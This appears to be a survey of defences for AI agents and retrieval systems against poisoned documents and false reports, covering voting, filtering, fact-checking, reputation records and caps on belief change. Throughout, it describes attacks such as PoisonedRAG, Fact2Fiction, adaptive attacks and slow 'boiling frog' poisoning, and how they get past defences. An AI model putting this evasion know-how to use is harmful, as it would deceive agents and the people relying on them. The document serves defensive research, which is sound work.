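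In benchmark tests of four attacks on small groups of agents, the classifiers flagged 77% to 90% of the malicious messages. They also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. One attack, which makes the group refuse its tasks, succeeded 74% to 95% of the time without the defence and 14% to 25% with it. He and colleagues say accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%, but in their results the error rate rose by as much as 4.1 percentage points.

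The factual accuracy classifier, which matters most against fabricated evidence, was the weakest. It flagged 33% of the messages that had no factual fault, while the other classifiers wrongly flagged 2% to 10%. The system therefore sends uncertain cases to a model that can search Google.

The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes any that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agents, but the attackers misbehaved persistently. He and colleagues argue that the record would also expose an agent that behaves well at first and then turns malicious, though they didn't test this. If an agent sent one message per query, was honest for fifteen queries and then lied for five, at most 25% of its messages would deserve a flag, so the rule would probably not remove it. The classifiers might still catch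 most of the lies individually, but any they miss would count as acceptable messages, because the record counts messages that look suspicious and doesn't track which claims later prove false.

### What to put in the record

A source's score should depend only on outcomes verified without relying on that source, anyone who may be working with it, or the agent's existing beliefs. For example, a supplier's promised delivery date is correct if the goods arrive that day. A new account number is correct if the supplier confirms it on a phone number the company already had. Unverified reports should not change the score.

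The agent should choose some reports to check at random, so that an attacker can't predict which lies will go unchecked. It should also check any report that could lead to a costly action before acting on it, because penalizing the source afterwards won't recover the money. Saving the reports and verified outcomes along with the trust score lets the agent recalculate it if a check turns out to have been wrong.

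An agent needs a separate record of a source's accuracy on each subject. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes a precedent in TRAVOS, a reputation system that calculates a separate beta score for each term on which one agent rates another. Suppose a supplier has given forty correct product specifications and then announces a new bank account. A single record would give the supplier a trust score of 0.98, so the announcement would multiply the odds that the account is genuine by 41. If the agent keeps separate records, the supplier's trust score on bank details is 0.5, and the announcement leaves those odds unchanged until somebody confirms it.

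Separate records for each subject fill up more slowly, and an honest source has to earn trust again on each subject. If the subjects are too narrow, most sources will never build a useful record. Grouping claims by what the agent might do with them is a reasonable compromise, with one record for claims that could redirect a payment and another for routine product details.

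## Comparing and checking evidence before accepting it

Even a source with a good record can pass on a false report, so an agent also needs to check evidence before using it. It can answer the question from each document separately and combine the answers, discard documents that look suspicious, or look for confirmation elsewhere. The first two methods use only documents the agent has already retrieved, while the third brings in new evidence but takes longer and costs more.

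### Giving each document one vote

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved documents into one input, where a single false document can change how the model reads the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the documents apart. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. The system retrieves a set of documents, usually ten.
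2. The model reads one document at a time and answers from that document alone, or says that it doesn't know.
3. The system counts the answers and returns the most common one.

Suppose eight of ten documents support answer A and two support B. If an attacker replaces two of A's documents with ones supporting B, A still wins 6 to 4. Replacing three produces a tie, and replacing four makes B the winner. Each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so an attacker has to replace at least *M*/2 documents to overcome a lead of *M* votes. This holds whatever the planted documents say, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

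In practice, the correct answer's lead is often much smaller. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that only 19% to 31% of the passages Google returned for three sets of test questions contained the correct answer word for word. If three of ten passages support the correct answer and the other seven don't answer the question, an attacker who replaces two of the three wins 2 to 1.

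Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to combine them. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords without seeing the documents. The other builds the answer one word or part of a word at a time, adding up the probabilities the model gives each candidate after reading each document. Each document can add at most 1 to a candidate's total.

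Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one of the ten passages. They used 100 questions per test and small models from 2023. On multiple-choice news questions, Mistral-7B with RobustRAG was right 81% of the time without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 71%. On free-text questions, RobustRAG with keyword counting scored 71% without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, and had a certified accuracy of 38%.

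The 38% is a guaranteed minimum, and accuracy under a real attack can be much higher. When Xiang and colleagues planted forged evidence in one passage, RobustRAG answered 72% of the questions correctly and ordinary RAG only 16%. The certified figure may be low partly because RobustRAG accepted a keyword if it appeared in three answers, or in a fifth of them if that was fewer. If five or fewer passages produced an answer, one planted passage was enough to get its keyword accepted.

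RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG and did worse on long answers. For short biographies, a language-model judge scored Mistral's output 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 64.8 with keyword counting and 71.2 with the word-by-word method. Reading documents separately also makes it hard to answer questions that require combining facts from different documents. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document could answer.

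### Selecting documents that agree

ReliabilityRAG, a defence by Shen and colleagues, also starts by getting a separate answer from each document. It discards documents that don't answer the question, then uses a small language model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It picks the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the main model the full text of those documents. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

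The main model receives whole documents instead of keywords, so it can still write good long answers. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contains false information. The news results are percentages of correct answers, and the biography results are a judge's scores out of 100.

| Task | Method | No attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked last |
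|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| News questions | RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| News questions | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies | Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

With a perfect contradiction checker, ReliabilityRAG would select exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth of them are malicious. For ten documents, two of them malicious, the checker would have to report false contradictions between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time, even under the most generous setting. Counting errors of all kinds, the checker they used is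 wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and about 30% of the time on a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet this condition.

ReliabilityRAG still works fairly well with a poor contradiction checker. In a test with injected commands, Shen and colleagues reversed the checker's results at random half the time, so those results carried no information. Accuracy was still 51% to 55%, compared with 12% to 49% for ordinary RAG. Much of the improvement in that test must therefore have come from something other than finding contradictions, such as discarding irrelevant passages.

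A version for 50 documents repeatedly samples two documents, choosing higher-ranked ones more often, and compares the answers from 20 samples. Shen and colleagues calculate that it keeps malicious documents out at least 97.9% of the time if they have a tenth of the total weight, which is about what the top-ranked document starts with. But in a test with injected commands, a malicious document ranked first got into the final selection for 61.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% for one ranked last. Discarding irrelevant documents gives the remaining ones more weight, which probably explains much of the gap between the calculation and the test. The method therefore suits subjects on which outsiders can't easily reach the top of the search results.

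Shen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the planted answer was worded so that the checker would rarely detect a contradiction with the correct one. The malicious document, which was ranked first, then passed the check for 72.4% of questions, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually still gave the correct answer. They tested only this adaptive attack and say that stronger ones need study.

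### Newer guarantees and what they cover

Two defences from summer 2026 compare documents as lists of numbers instead of comparing their answers. Both come with proofs, but neither proof guarantees a correct answer in general.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every combination of a fixed number of documents and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the combinations. The paper proves a limit on how far planted documents can move the numerical summary the system passes on, but a small movement could still change the answer. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate was 1%.

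The method needs more than half of the combinations to be clean, which is stricter than needing more than half of the documents to be. Ten documents make 45 pairs. With two poisoned documents, 28 pairs are clean, but with three, only 21 are, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate open model that reads it with the question. They discard documents whose effect is far from that of the majority and keep at most half. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if the honest ones are in the majority and the poisoned ones have a clearly different effect on the model. They say the second condition won't hold for every false document.

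In its developers' tests, RAGSentinel remained effective against three adaptive attacks. The attackers knew every step of the method but had no access to the separate model. Since that model can be any public one, an attacker might practise on several likely candidates, much as PipePoison's designers did on copies of common agent systems.

### What no vote can repair

All of these methods fail if the attacker controls most of the documents that answer the question. For example, PoisonedRAG's five planted texts could fill a list of five results, so every result would give the same wrong answer.

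*CamoDocs* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG succeeded 52.4% of the time against RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues had measured success rates of at most 15%, but with only one corrupted passage in ten. If planted documents made up a larger share in the later test, that would explain the gap.

Voting also can't correct for documents that the search never returned. In their survey of misinformation attacks, Wei and colleagues distinguish manipulating the search from planting or altering documents. They also describe attacks that reword the claim being checked so that the system looks for different evidence. Searching with several wordings may help, because an attacker then has to influence each search's results.

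Voting among documents can also reject the truth. When a supplier changes its bank account, for example, one document may give the new number while nine still give the old one, and outlier detection would treat the correct document as an attack. Voting also counts ten copies of one original as ten votes, and it can miss a misleading selection of true statements because they may not contradict each other. The agent should therefore group documents by origin before counting votes, and check a recent correction separately instead of letting older documents outvote it.

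### Filtering out suspicious documents

TrustRAG, a filter from 2025, first looks for a tight cluster of similar documents among the search results, because an attacker who writes several texts for one question tends to make them alike. It then uses the model's existing knowledge to find and resolve conflicts.

The first stage works best against repetitive attacks. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on a fact-checking system called DEFAME, clustering cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 33.5% to 10.0%. The paper's own attack uses more varied texts, and clustering cut its success rate only from 42.4% to 26.0%. Honest documents can also form a tight cluster, for example when several newspapers print the same agency report.

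The second stage is weakest when the agent most needs its documents. A model that doesn't know the answer can't recognise a false one, and a model with an outdated belief may reject a correction. *CamoDocs* tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, whose questions the model could seldom answer from memory, and on HotpotQA, whose older questions it often could.

| Questions | Documents and attack | Documents removed | Correct answers | Attack success |
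|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | No documents | 100% | 3.3% | – |
| NeoQA | Ordinary RAG, no attack | 0% | 29.1% | – |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG, no attack | 91.5% | 5.8% | – |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG, CamoDocs attack | 55.2% | 9.1% | 23.3% |
| HotpotQA | No documents | 100% | 37.2% | – |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RAG, no attack | 0% | 49.1% | – |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG, no attack | 12.8% | 43.7% | – |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG, CamoDocs attack | 25.5% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

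On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the honest documents, so the agent did little better than if it had retrieved nothing. Testing only on HotpotQA would have hidden most of this damage, because the model could often answer those questions from memory.

A-MemGuard applies a similar comparison to an agent's memory. It retrieves several related memories, works out the reasoning each would lead to, and treats reasoning that departs from the rest as suspect. This can expose a memory that looks harmless until the agent acts on it. But it depends on most of the retrieved memories being sound. If an agent has written three reports based on one poisoned note, the reports and the note will agree, and an accurate memory may look like the exception.

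Attacks can still get past several filters combined. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that cut the original PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 79% to 1% on a store of 2.68 million passages. But under adaptive attacks the layers could fail together, because they all relied on the same retrieved documents. A defender gains more from layers that use different information, such as a vote among documents followed by a check against the company's own records.

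A defence can also create errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence, and found that some defences made the model give the attacker's answer when it otherwise wouldn't have. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 questions without a defence and 15 with it, the defence may have prevented 15 errors, or prevented 20 and caused 5. To tell which, an assessor has to compare the results question by question, and include honest documents, as with Deceptive Intent Shielding.

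### Fact-checking as self-defence

Schlichtkrull argues that an agent should check retrieved claims as a fact-checker would, by looking for outside evidence and assessing the sources. Researchers have already built automated systems that check news and political claims, and he proposes that agents use them to defend themselves. The main advantage is that the agent looks for evidence the attacker may not have anticipated. But the fact-checker also has to read documents, and those could also be crafted by an attacker.

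He et al. show how serious this is by attacking DEFAME and another system, InFact. Both systems break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each, and combine the results. Splitting the claim up gives some protection against ordinary poisoning. For example, a forged document might support the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement, but a checker that also asks who first published the letter will find that it came from a satirical website.

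Fact2Fiction attacks fact-checkers that split a claim into smaller questions. It predicts those questions and plants evidence for each one, so that the separate answers support the same false verdict. It also uses the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts, which show which evidence mattered most.

The tests used claims that the systems had originally judged correctly, with an average of 823 pieces of web evidence per claim. The attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict. Percentages in the first column are relative to the amount of clean evidence.

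| Planted evidence | System | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 8.9 |
| 1% | InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| 8% | DEFAME | 42.4% | 63.6% | 21.2 |
| 8% | InFact | 45.3% | 59.9% | 14.6 |

When only 1% of the items were planted, or about eight per claim, most of the gain came from concentrating them on the questions that mattered most. When He and colleagues spread the planted items evenly, the success rate fell to 34.6% on DEFAME and 33.6% on InFact, about the same as PoisonedRAG's. A fact-checker could make this targeting harder by withholding its explanations from the public, but users would then have more trouble spotting mistakes. An agent that checks claims for its owner can avoid much of this conflict by showing the explanations only to the owner.

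These are benchmark results, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, and He and colleagues placed the false items directly in the evidence collection. An attacker on the live web would also have to get them into search results. Even so, searching the open web again is weak confirmation. Stronger confirmation comes from a source the attacker can't alter, such as an official register, the company's own payment records, or a phone number the owner already had.

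### When to pay for a check

Comparing ten documents is often fast enough to do every time. In Shen and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, it raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Outside confirmation may take minutes or need a person, so an agent should seek it only when it is likely to be worth the time or effort.

One such case is a costly decision. Let *f* be the probability that the claim is false, *d* the probability that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from acting on a false claim, and *c* the cost of the check, including any delay. Checking is worthwhile on average if

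$$f\times d\times L>c$$

With *f* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.9, checking a $40,000 payment prevents an average loss of $360, which easily justifies a phone call. Checking a $20 purchase saves an average of 18 cents. Attackers also prefer valuable targets, so *f* is likely to be higher when more money is at stake.

An agent also has reason to check evidence that would change its beliefs by a large amount. Suppose it gives a claim a confidence of 0.10, then finds a document that it would expect to see 84% of the time if the claim were true and 4% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 21, which raises its confidence to 0.70. If there is also a 10% chance that somebody would forge such a document when the claim is false, the 4% becomes about 14%, the likelihood ratio falls to 6, and the confidence should rise only to 0.40. A small chance of forgery thus most weakens the evidence that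 is strong enough to change the agent's mind, and a check that rules out forgery restores that evidence's full strength.

When all the agent's evidence comes from one origin, comparing the documents adds no new information, so the agent should also seek confirmation from someone who observed the fact separately. If it can't get that confirmation, it should tell its owner that the claim depends on one unconfirmed source, and avoid any action that would be hard to reverse.

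An attacker who knows that large changes in confidence trigger a check can try to shift a belief gradually, using reports that each change it too little to trigger one. The agent should therefore measure the change from the confidence level it last verified, not just from the level after the previous report.

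## Limiting how fast a belief can change

Checks will miss some false reports, so a defender may also want to limit how far those reports can move a belief. Update inertia is any rule that makes a belief move less, or more slowly, than the new evidence alone would. It takes four forms, and an attacker can get around each in a different way.

| Form of inertia | What the rule does | How an attacker can get round it |
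|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Treats the existing belief as if it rested on many earlier observations | Send more reports |
| Cap on each change | Limits how far one report can move the belief | Spread the claim over more reports |
| Cap per unit of time | Limits the total movement in a day or a week | Continue for longer |
| Pull back to a baseline | Draws the belief towards a fixed starting value at every update | Plant the false belief before the defender fixes the baseline |

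None of these rules can tell a true report from a false one, so they protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

Two recent systems turn such rules into formulas. Both store an agent's confidence as a number outside the language model, and researchers built both to simulate how opinions change in discussion. The formulas predict how the rules would respond to an attacker, but neither team tested its system as a defence, so those predictions remain unconfirmed.

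### Limiting each argument

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, describe a system that breaks each incoming message into separate arguments. It marks each argument as for or against a claim and gives it a strength *s* between 0 and 1. It then adds the arguments up in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\;=\;\sum_{\text{starting}}\pm\ln(1+a\,s_i)\;+\;\sum_{\text{later}}\pm\ln(1+u\,s_i)$$

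The sign is positive for an argument in favour and negative for one against. The anchoring *a* weights the agent's starting arguments, and the uptake *u* weights later ones.

Because no argument's strength exceeds 1, a later argument can multiply or divide the odds by at most 1 + *u*, where *u* is the uptake. To lower an agent's confidence from 0.9 to below 0.5, an attacker needs four full-strength arguments when *u* is 1 and thirteen when *u* is 0.2.

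In simulated 15-round debates against a scripted opponent, agents built on GPT-4o-mini began with a confidence of about 0.97. Their confidence fell to about 0.9 with an uptake of 0.2 and to about 0.25 with an uptake of 1. The lower uptake limited the drop as intended, although these runs used an earlier version of the rule.

Anchoring is a less convenient control because it changes the agent's confidence as well as its resistance to change, so a defender can't use it to make an agent hold a moderate belief firmly. For example, with eight starting arguments of strength 0.75, increasing *a* from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the starting confidence from 0.75 to 0.97.

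The Belief Engine also limits the effect of repetition. It compares the meaning of each new argument with those already in memory on the same side. If two are close enough, it counts only the stronger one and archives the other. Ten rewordings of one argument should count as one, which plain text matching can't guarantee. To get the effect of ten, an attacker would have to write ten different arguments, though a language model can do that. Like other ways of discounting repetition, the rule also discards some honest confirmation.

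Two details of the engine would need to change before anyone used it for defence. First, it scores an argument's strength from the text, which is a form of content-inferred trust, and it applies the same uptake whoever is speaking. Second, a stronger near-duplicate can replace one of the agent's starting arguments. If the replacement then counts at *u* instead of *a*, as the published description implies, an attacker could weaken a belief by agreeing with it. For an agent with *a* = 0.8, *u* = 0.1 and eight starting arguments of strength 0.7, replacing all eight with versions of strength 0.75 would lower its confidence from 0.97 to 0.64. Letting the replacement keep the old argument's weight would prevent this.

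Yang and colleagues also looked for the settings that best reproduced how 2,495 people changed their minds in online discussions. A high uptake best matched people who moved in the direction of the evidence, and an uptake near zero best matched people who didn't move. Because these settings were fitted to human behaviour rather than to the truth, a defender can't use them to decide which setting to choose.

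### A strong prior and a pull back to the baseline

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's confidence in a belief from the belief's resistance to change. Its Bayesian Chronicle Agents keep two running counts for each belief, *A* for evidence in favour and *B* for evidence against, and confidence is *A*/(*A* + *B*). The starting counts, *A*₀ and *B*₀, add up to the prior strength, *k*. An agent that starts with counts of 3.6 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.9, and so does one that starts with 14.4 and 1.6, but the same new evidence changes the second agent's confidence less because its *k* is 16 instead of 4.

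A language model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each message supports the claim. If the rating is *e* and each message has a weight of 1, the update is

$$A\leftarrow A_0+g\,(A-A_0)+e,\qquad B\leftarrow B_0+g\,(B-B_0)+(1-e)$$

The forgetting factor *g* shrinks the evidence the agent has gathered since the start but leaves the starting counts alone, which pulls the belief back toward the baseline. At *g* = 1, no evidence fades, so there is no pull. Akbar and colleagues used *g* = 0.7.

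The table follows an agent that starts at 0.90 and hears only messages that flatly contradict its belief.

| Contrary messages | *k* = 4, no forgetting | *k* = 16, no forgetting | *k* = 4, *g* = 0.7 | *k* = 16, *g* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.497 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.745 |

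Without forgetting, a strong prior only raises the number of messages the attacker needs, from 4 to 13. Its effect is much like trusting every source less. The first message moves the *k* = 4 agent as far as Bayes' rule would for a source trusted at 0.78, and the *k* = 16 agent as far as it would for a source trusted at 0.62.

With forgetting, the flood reaches a limit, because each new message adds only as much as fades from the earlier ones. If *p*₀ is the starting confidence, steady contrary messages bring it down to

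$$p_0\times\frac{k}{k+\frac{1}{1-g}}$$

For *k* = 16 and *g* = 0.7, this is about 0.745, however long the flood lasts. For *k* = 4, it is about 0.49, so the belief is overturned, but only after ten messages instead of four.

The arithmetic is the same when the starting belief is false and the messages are honest. The *k* = 16 agent with forgetting would still be about 74.5% confident in the falsehood after a thousand honest corrections. Without forgetting, 13 corrections would be enough to change its mind. With *g* = 0.7 and a starting confidence of 0.9, honest corrections can never change the agent's mind once *k* reaches about 4.2. Slow updating doesn't always prevent correction. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2020) gives conditions under which agents in an inertial version of a social-learning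 model still learn the truth eventually. The model assumes a steady supply of honest observations.

Forgetting helps an agent recover from an attack. Suppose the *k* = 16 agent hears 50 false messages, then five honest ones that support its original, true belief. With forgetting, the honest messages raise its confidence from 0.745 to 0.89, almost back to where it started, compared with a rise from 0.22 to 0.27 without forgetting. But forgetting also weakens true corrections over time, so a defender who has confirmed a correction must change the baseline itself. Otherwise the agent will drift back to the error as other messages arrive.

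### Attackers inside a group of agents

Akbar and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents, built on four language models, that discussed an invented town's transport policy. In one experiment, some agents were committed to a view and never changed it, while the rest had a *k* of 4. As the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%, the average belief of the others moved steadily towards the committed agents' view on all four models, with no tipping point. Some earlier work on committed minorities found a tipping point, but this update rule can't produce one because each step is a weighted average.

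For a defender, a smooth response means that a small group of compromised agents won't suddenly take over, but also that no group is too small to have an effect. In the formula, the size of the effect depends heavily on forgetting. Suppose the honest agents start with a confidence of 0.10 in a false claim. With *g* = 0.7, their confidence rises to about 0.14 and stays there if committed agents make up 5% of the group, or to about 0.23 if they make up 20%. Without forgetting, committed agents eventually win whatever their share. The honest agents pass one half after hearing about 80 messages each when the share is 20%, but only after more than half a million when it is 5%, so the danger from a very small group is mostly theoretical.

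Another of their experiments shows an anchor resisting a small, steady, unplanned bias. Each language model slightly distorted the opinions it wrote or read. In groups with almost no prior strength (*k* = 0.1), the average belief should have stayed at 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, whose errors cancelled out. It ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because their errors leaned one way and accumulated in the agents' beliefs. Groups that included strongly anchored agents stayed close to the theoretical values on all four models.

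The distortion also makes an agent's effective *k* differ from its configured value. When Akbar and colleagues estimated *k* from the agents' behaviour, agents configured with a *k* of 4 behaved as if it were 2.5 to 3.8. A defender should therefore measure how far messages move an agent instead of relying on the configured value.

### What economists mean by inertial updating

In economics, inertia has a somewhat different meaning. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider someone who hears that 80% of similar patients improved but doesn't know how the source arrived at the figure, and so can't work out a likelihood ratio. In their theory, the person adopts whichever belief consistent with the statement is closest to their old one. For example, someone who assigned a probability of 0.5 to no improvement, 0.3 to partial improvement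 and 0.2 to complete improvement might move to 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps the ratio of partial to complete improvement the same.

This kind of inertia affects only what the statement does not specify. The basic theory assumes that the person fully trusts the source, so an attacker could set a belief by stating it. Dominiak and colleagues also describe a weighted version in which the person moves only part of the way. This reduces the effect of a single report, but an attacker can overcome it by repeating the report if the agent takes each result as its new starting point. An agent that moves halfway towards a claimed probability of 0.1 each time would go from 0.9 to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2. The pull in Bayesian Chronicle Agents avoids this because its baseline stays fixed.

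*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) treats human inertia as a response to the costs of changing a belief, such as mental effort and loss of standing in a group. A software agent may have comparable costs, such as when it has to abandon a half-finished plan. But these costs are unrelated to deception, so a defender can't use them to work out how much inertia an agent needs to resist an attack.

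### A limit per day

An attacker can get around a cap on each change by sending more messages, but a cap on total change per day applies no matter how many arrive. Suppose an agent's beliefs can each move by at most 0.2 in log-odds a day. A confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.197, so an attacker using the full limit every day would need 11 days to bring it down to 0.5. A check after seven days would find it at 0.69, well below where it started but still above 0.5.

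The cap is useful because it gives an audit time to find the problem. If nobody checks the belief, the cap only delays the attacker's result from the first day to the eleventh. As with any gradual shift, the audit has to compare the belief with its last verified value. Checking only whether the agent still thinks the claim is true would miss a shift to 0.69.

A defender can work out how often to check from the cap and from the confidence at which the agent's behaviour changes:

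$$\text{days available}=\frac{\text{log-odds now}-\text{log-odds at which the agent acts differently}}{\text{daily cap}}$$

A time cap protects firm beliefs much better than tentative ones. If the cap lets a belief's log-odds move by 0.2 a day, an attacker can push a belief from 0.6 to 0.5 in just over two days, so a weekly check would come too late. A weekly check would also miss a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which takes just over four days and matters if the agent stops relying on the belief below 0.8. An attacker may also push several related beliefs at once. If a choice of supplier depends equally on three separate claims, and each moves by 0.2 a day, the case for that supplier can weaken by 0.6 a day.

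The designer also has to decide what happens to evidence above the cap. If the agent discards it, ten honest reports in one day count no more than one. If the agent saves it for later, a single burst can keep moving the belief long after the attacker has stopped. Ten reports from sources trusted at 0.8 add up to 13.9 in log-odds, which would take 69 days to apply. Saving the evidence is still better if someone reviews it while it waits, because they can delete a false report before it has had most of its effect.

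A daily cap on how much a belief can change delays honest corrections as long as it delays manipulation. This delay may be acceptable for a supplier's general reputation, but not for a product recall or a warning that an account has been hacked.

### Slow poisoning

An attacker who knows about a cap can stay below it. Security researchers have studied this tactic in systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Because normal traffic changes, these systems keep learning, and an attacker can gradually teach them to accept an attack. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) call this a Boiling Frog strategy in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

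The test used traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main connection points. The attacker added junk traffic at one of these points so that the detector would later miss a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of such floods. Adding 10% more traffic for one week raised the miss rate to 24%. Increasing the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks raised it to 50%. The slow attack added more traffic overall, about 16%, but each weekly rise was small.

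Going slowly isn't enough for an attacker to avoid detection. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) points out that the attacker's changes also must not look anomalous or make the detector start flagging normal data. Defenders can therefore watch for false alarms on normal data too.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attack can get. Their detector averages its training data to find a centre and accepts anything within a fixed radius of it. The attacker's best move is always to add a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want to hide. The centre then moves slightly that way, and the edge moves with it. Kloft and Laskov measure how far the centre moves in multiples of the radius, and assume the attacker knows the detector and its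 data exactly.

The table applies their results to a detector that starts with 1,000 training points. In the formulas, *n* is the number of starting points, *i* is the number of points the attacker adds, and *v* is the attacker's share of new data.

| Learning rule | Largest shift | To shift by 1 radius | To shift by 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data, attacker supplies every new point | ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | About 1,700 points | About 19,000 points |
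| Keeps a fixed amount of data, attacker supplies every new point | *i*/*n* | 1,000 points | 3,000 points |
| Keeps a fixed amount of data, attacker supplies a share *v* | *v*/(1 − *v*) on average | Half of all new data | Three quarters of all new data |

A detector that keeps all its data becomes steadily harder to move, but also slow to adapt to honest changes. One that keeps only a fixed amount of data adapts better, but an attacker can move its centre any distance at a constant rate. Limiting the attacker's share of the data limits how far the centre can move, because honest data pulls it back more strongly the further it has moved, until the pull balances the attacker's push. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, even with unlimited time.

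That limit assumes the detector keeps accepting honest data. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts rejecting honest points, so they pull less on the centre and the attacker can move it faster. An agent that uses a planted belief to lower its trust in honest sources has the same problem. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to return the system to a saved safe state and pause learning when the false-alarm rate passes a set level. With a 1% limit on false alarms, an attacker with 5% of the data can shift the centre by at most about 0.06 radii on average.

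A small shift is safe only if the attacker needs a larger one. In tests on real web traffic, an attacker with full control of new data could hide an attack by adding points equal to at most 35% of the original 250. The shift was about half as fast as the formula for a fixed amount of data allows, so the hardest of these attacks needed a shift of roughly 0.18 radii. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker would need to control about 15% of the traffic to cause a shift that large.

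### What the bounds mean for an agent's beliefs

These results concern numerical detectors and apply only partly to an agent. Kloft and Laskov's detector takes an average, whereas Bayes' rule adds evidence up. If an attacker supplies six of every ten reports and the agent trusts all of them at 0.8, each batch of ten divides the odds of the truth by 16, and the belief keeps moving for as long as the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies four of every ten, each batch multiplies the odds by 16 instead. Under this rule, the belief moves away from the truth when the attacker supplies more than half of the reports and toward it when the attacker supplies fewer than half.

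In both cases, the attacker's share of the evidence matters more than the number of messages. A defender should measure that share separately for each question, because an attacker who supplies a tiny fraction of everything an agent reads may supply everything it reads on an obscure subject. Capping how much one origin can contribute to a belief would address this more directly than capping how fast the belief can change, provided the agent can recognise Sybil identities as a single origin.

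Forgetting can help the attacker or limit the damage, depending on what the system forgets. Kloft and Laskov found that discarding old data helps the attacker, because a detector with a fixed amount of data eventually loses its original, clean data along with the rest. In Bayesian Chronicle Agents, by Akbar and colleagues, forgetting limits the damage because the agents forget only what arrived after the start. A defender who wants an agent to forget should therefore exempt a verified baseline and let only newer, unverified evidence fade.

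### Agents that already ignore what they see

Some agents change their beliefs too slowly even without an added limit. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents doing household tasks in text-based simulations. An agent looking for a knife might read that there is one on the table in front of it and still decide to keep searching. They report that ignoring observations in this way was the main cause of failure on the ALFWorld benchmark.

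Wang and colleagues examined 100 such cases by asking yes-or-no questions about the situation and comparing the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". Before acting, the agents had no strong view on average. After acting, but before seeing the result, they formed a strong and wrong expectation. Reading the result moved them slightly towards the truth, but on average they stayed on the wrong side, which Wang and colleagues call belief inertia. When a correct description of the situation was added to the agents' input, their beliefs became correct and they completed more of the tasks, so the stale beliefs had held them back rather than a lack of ability.

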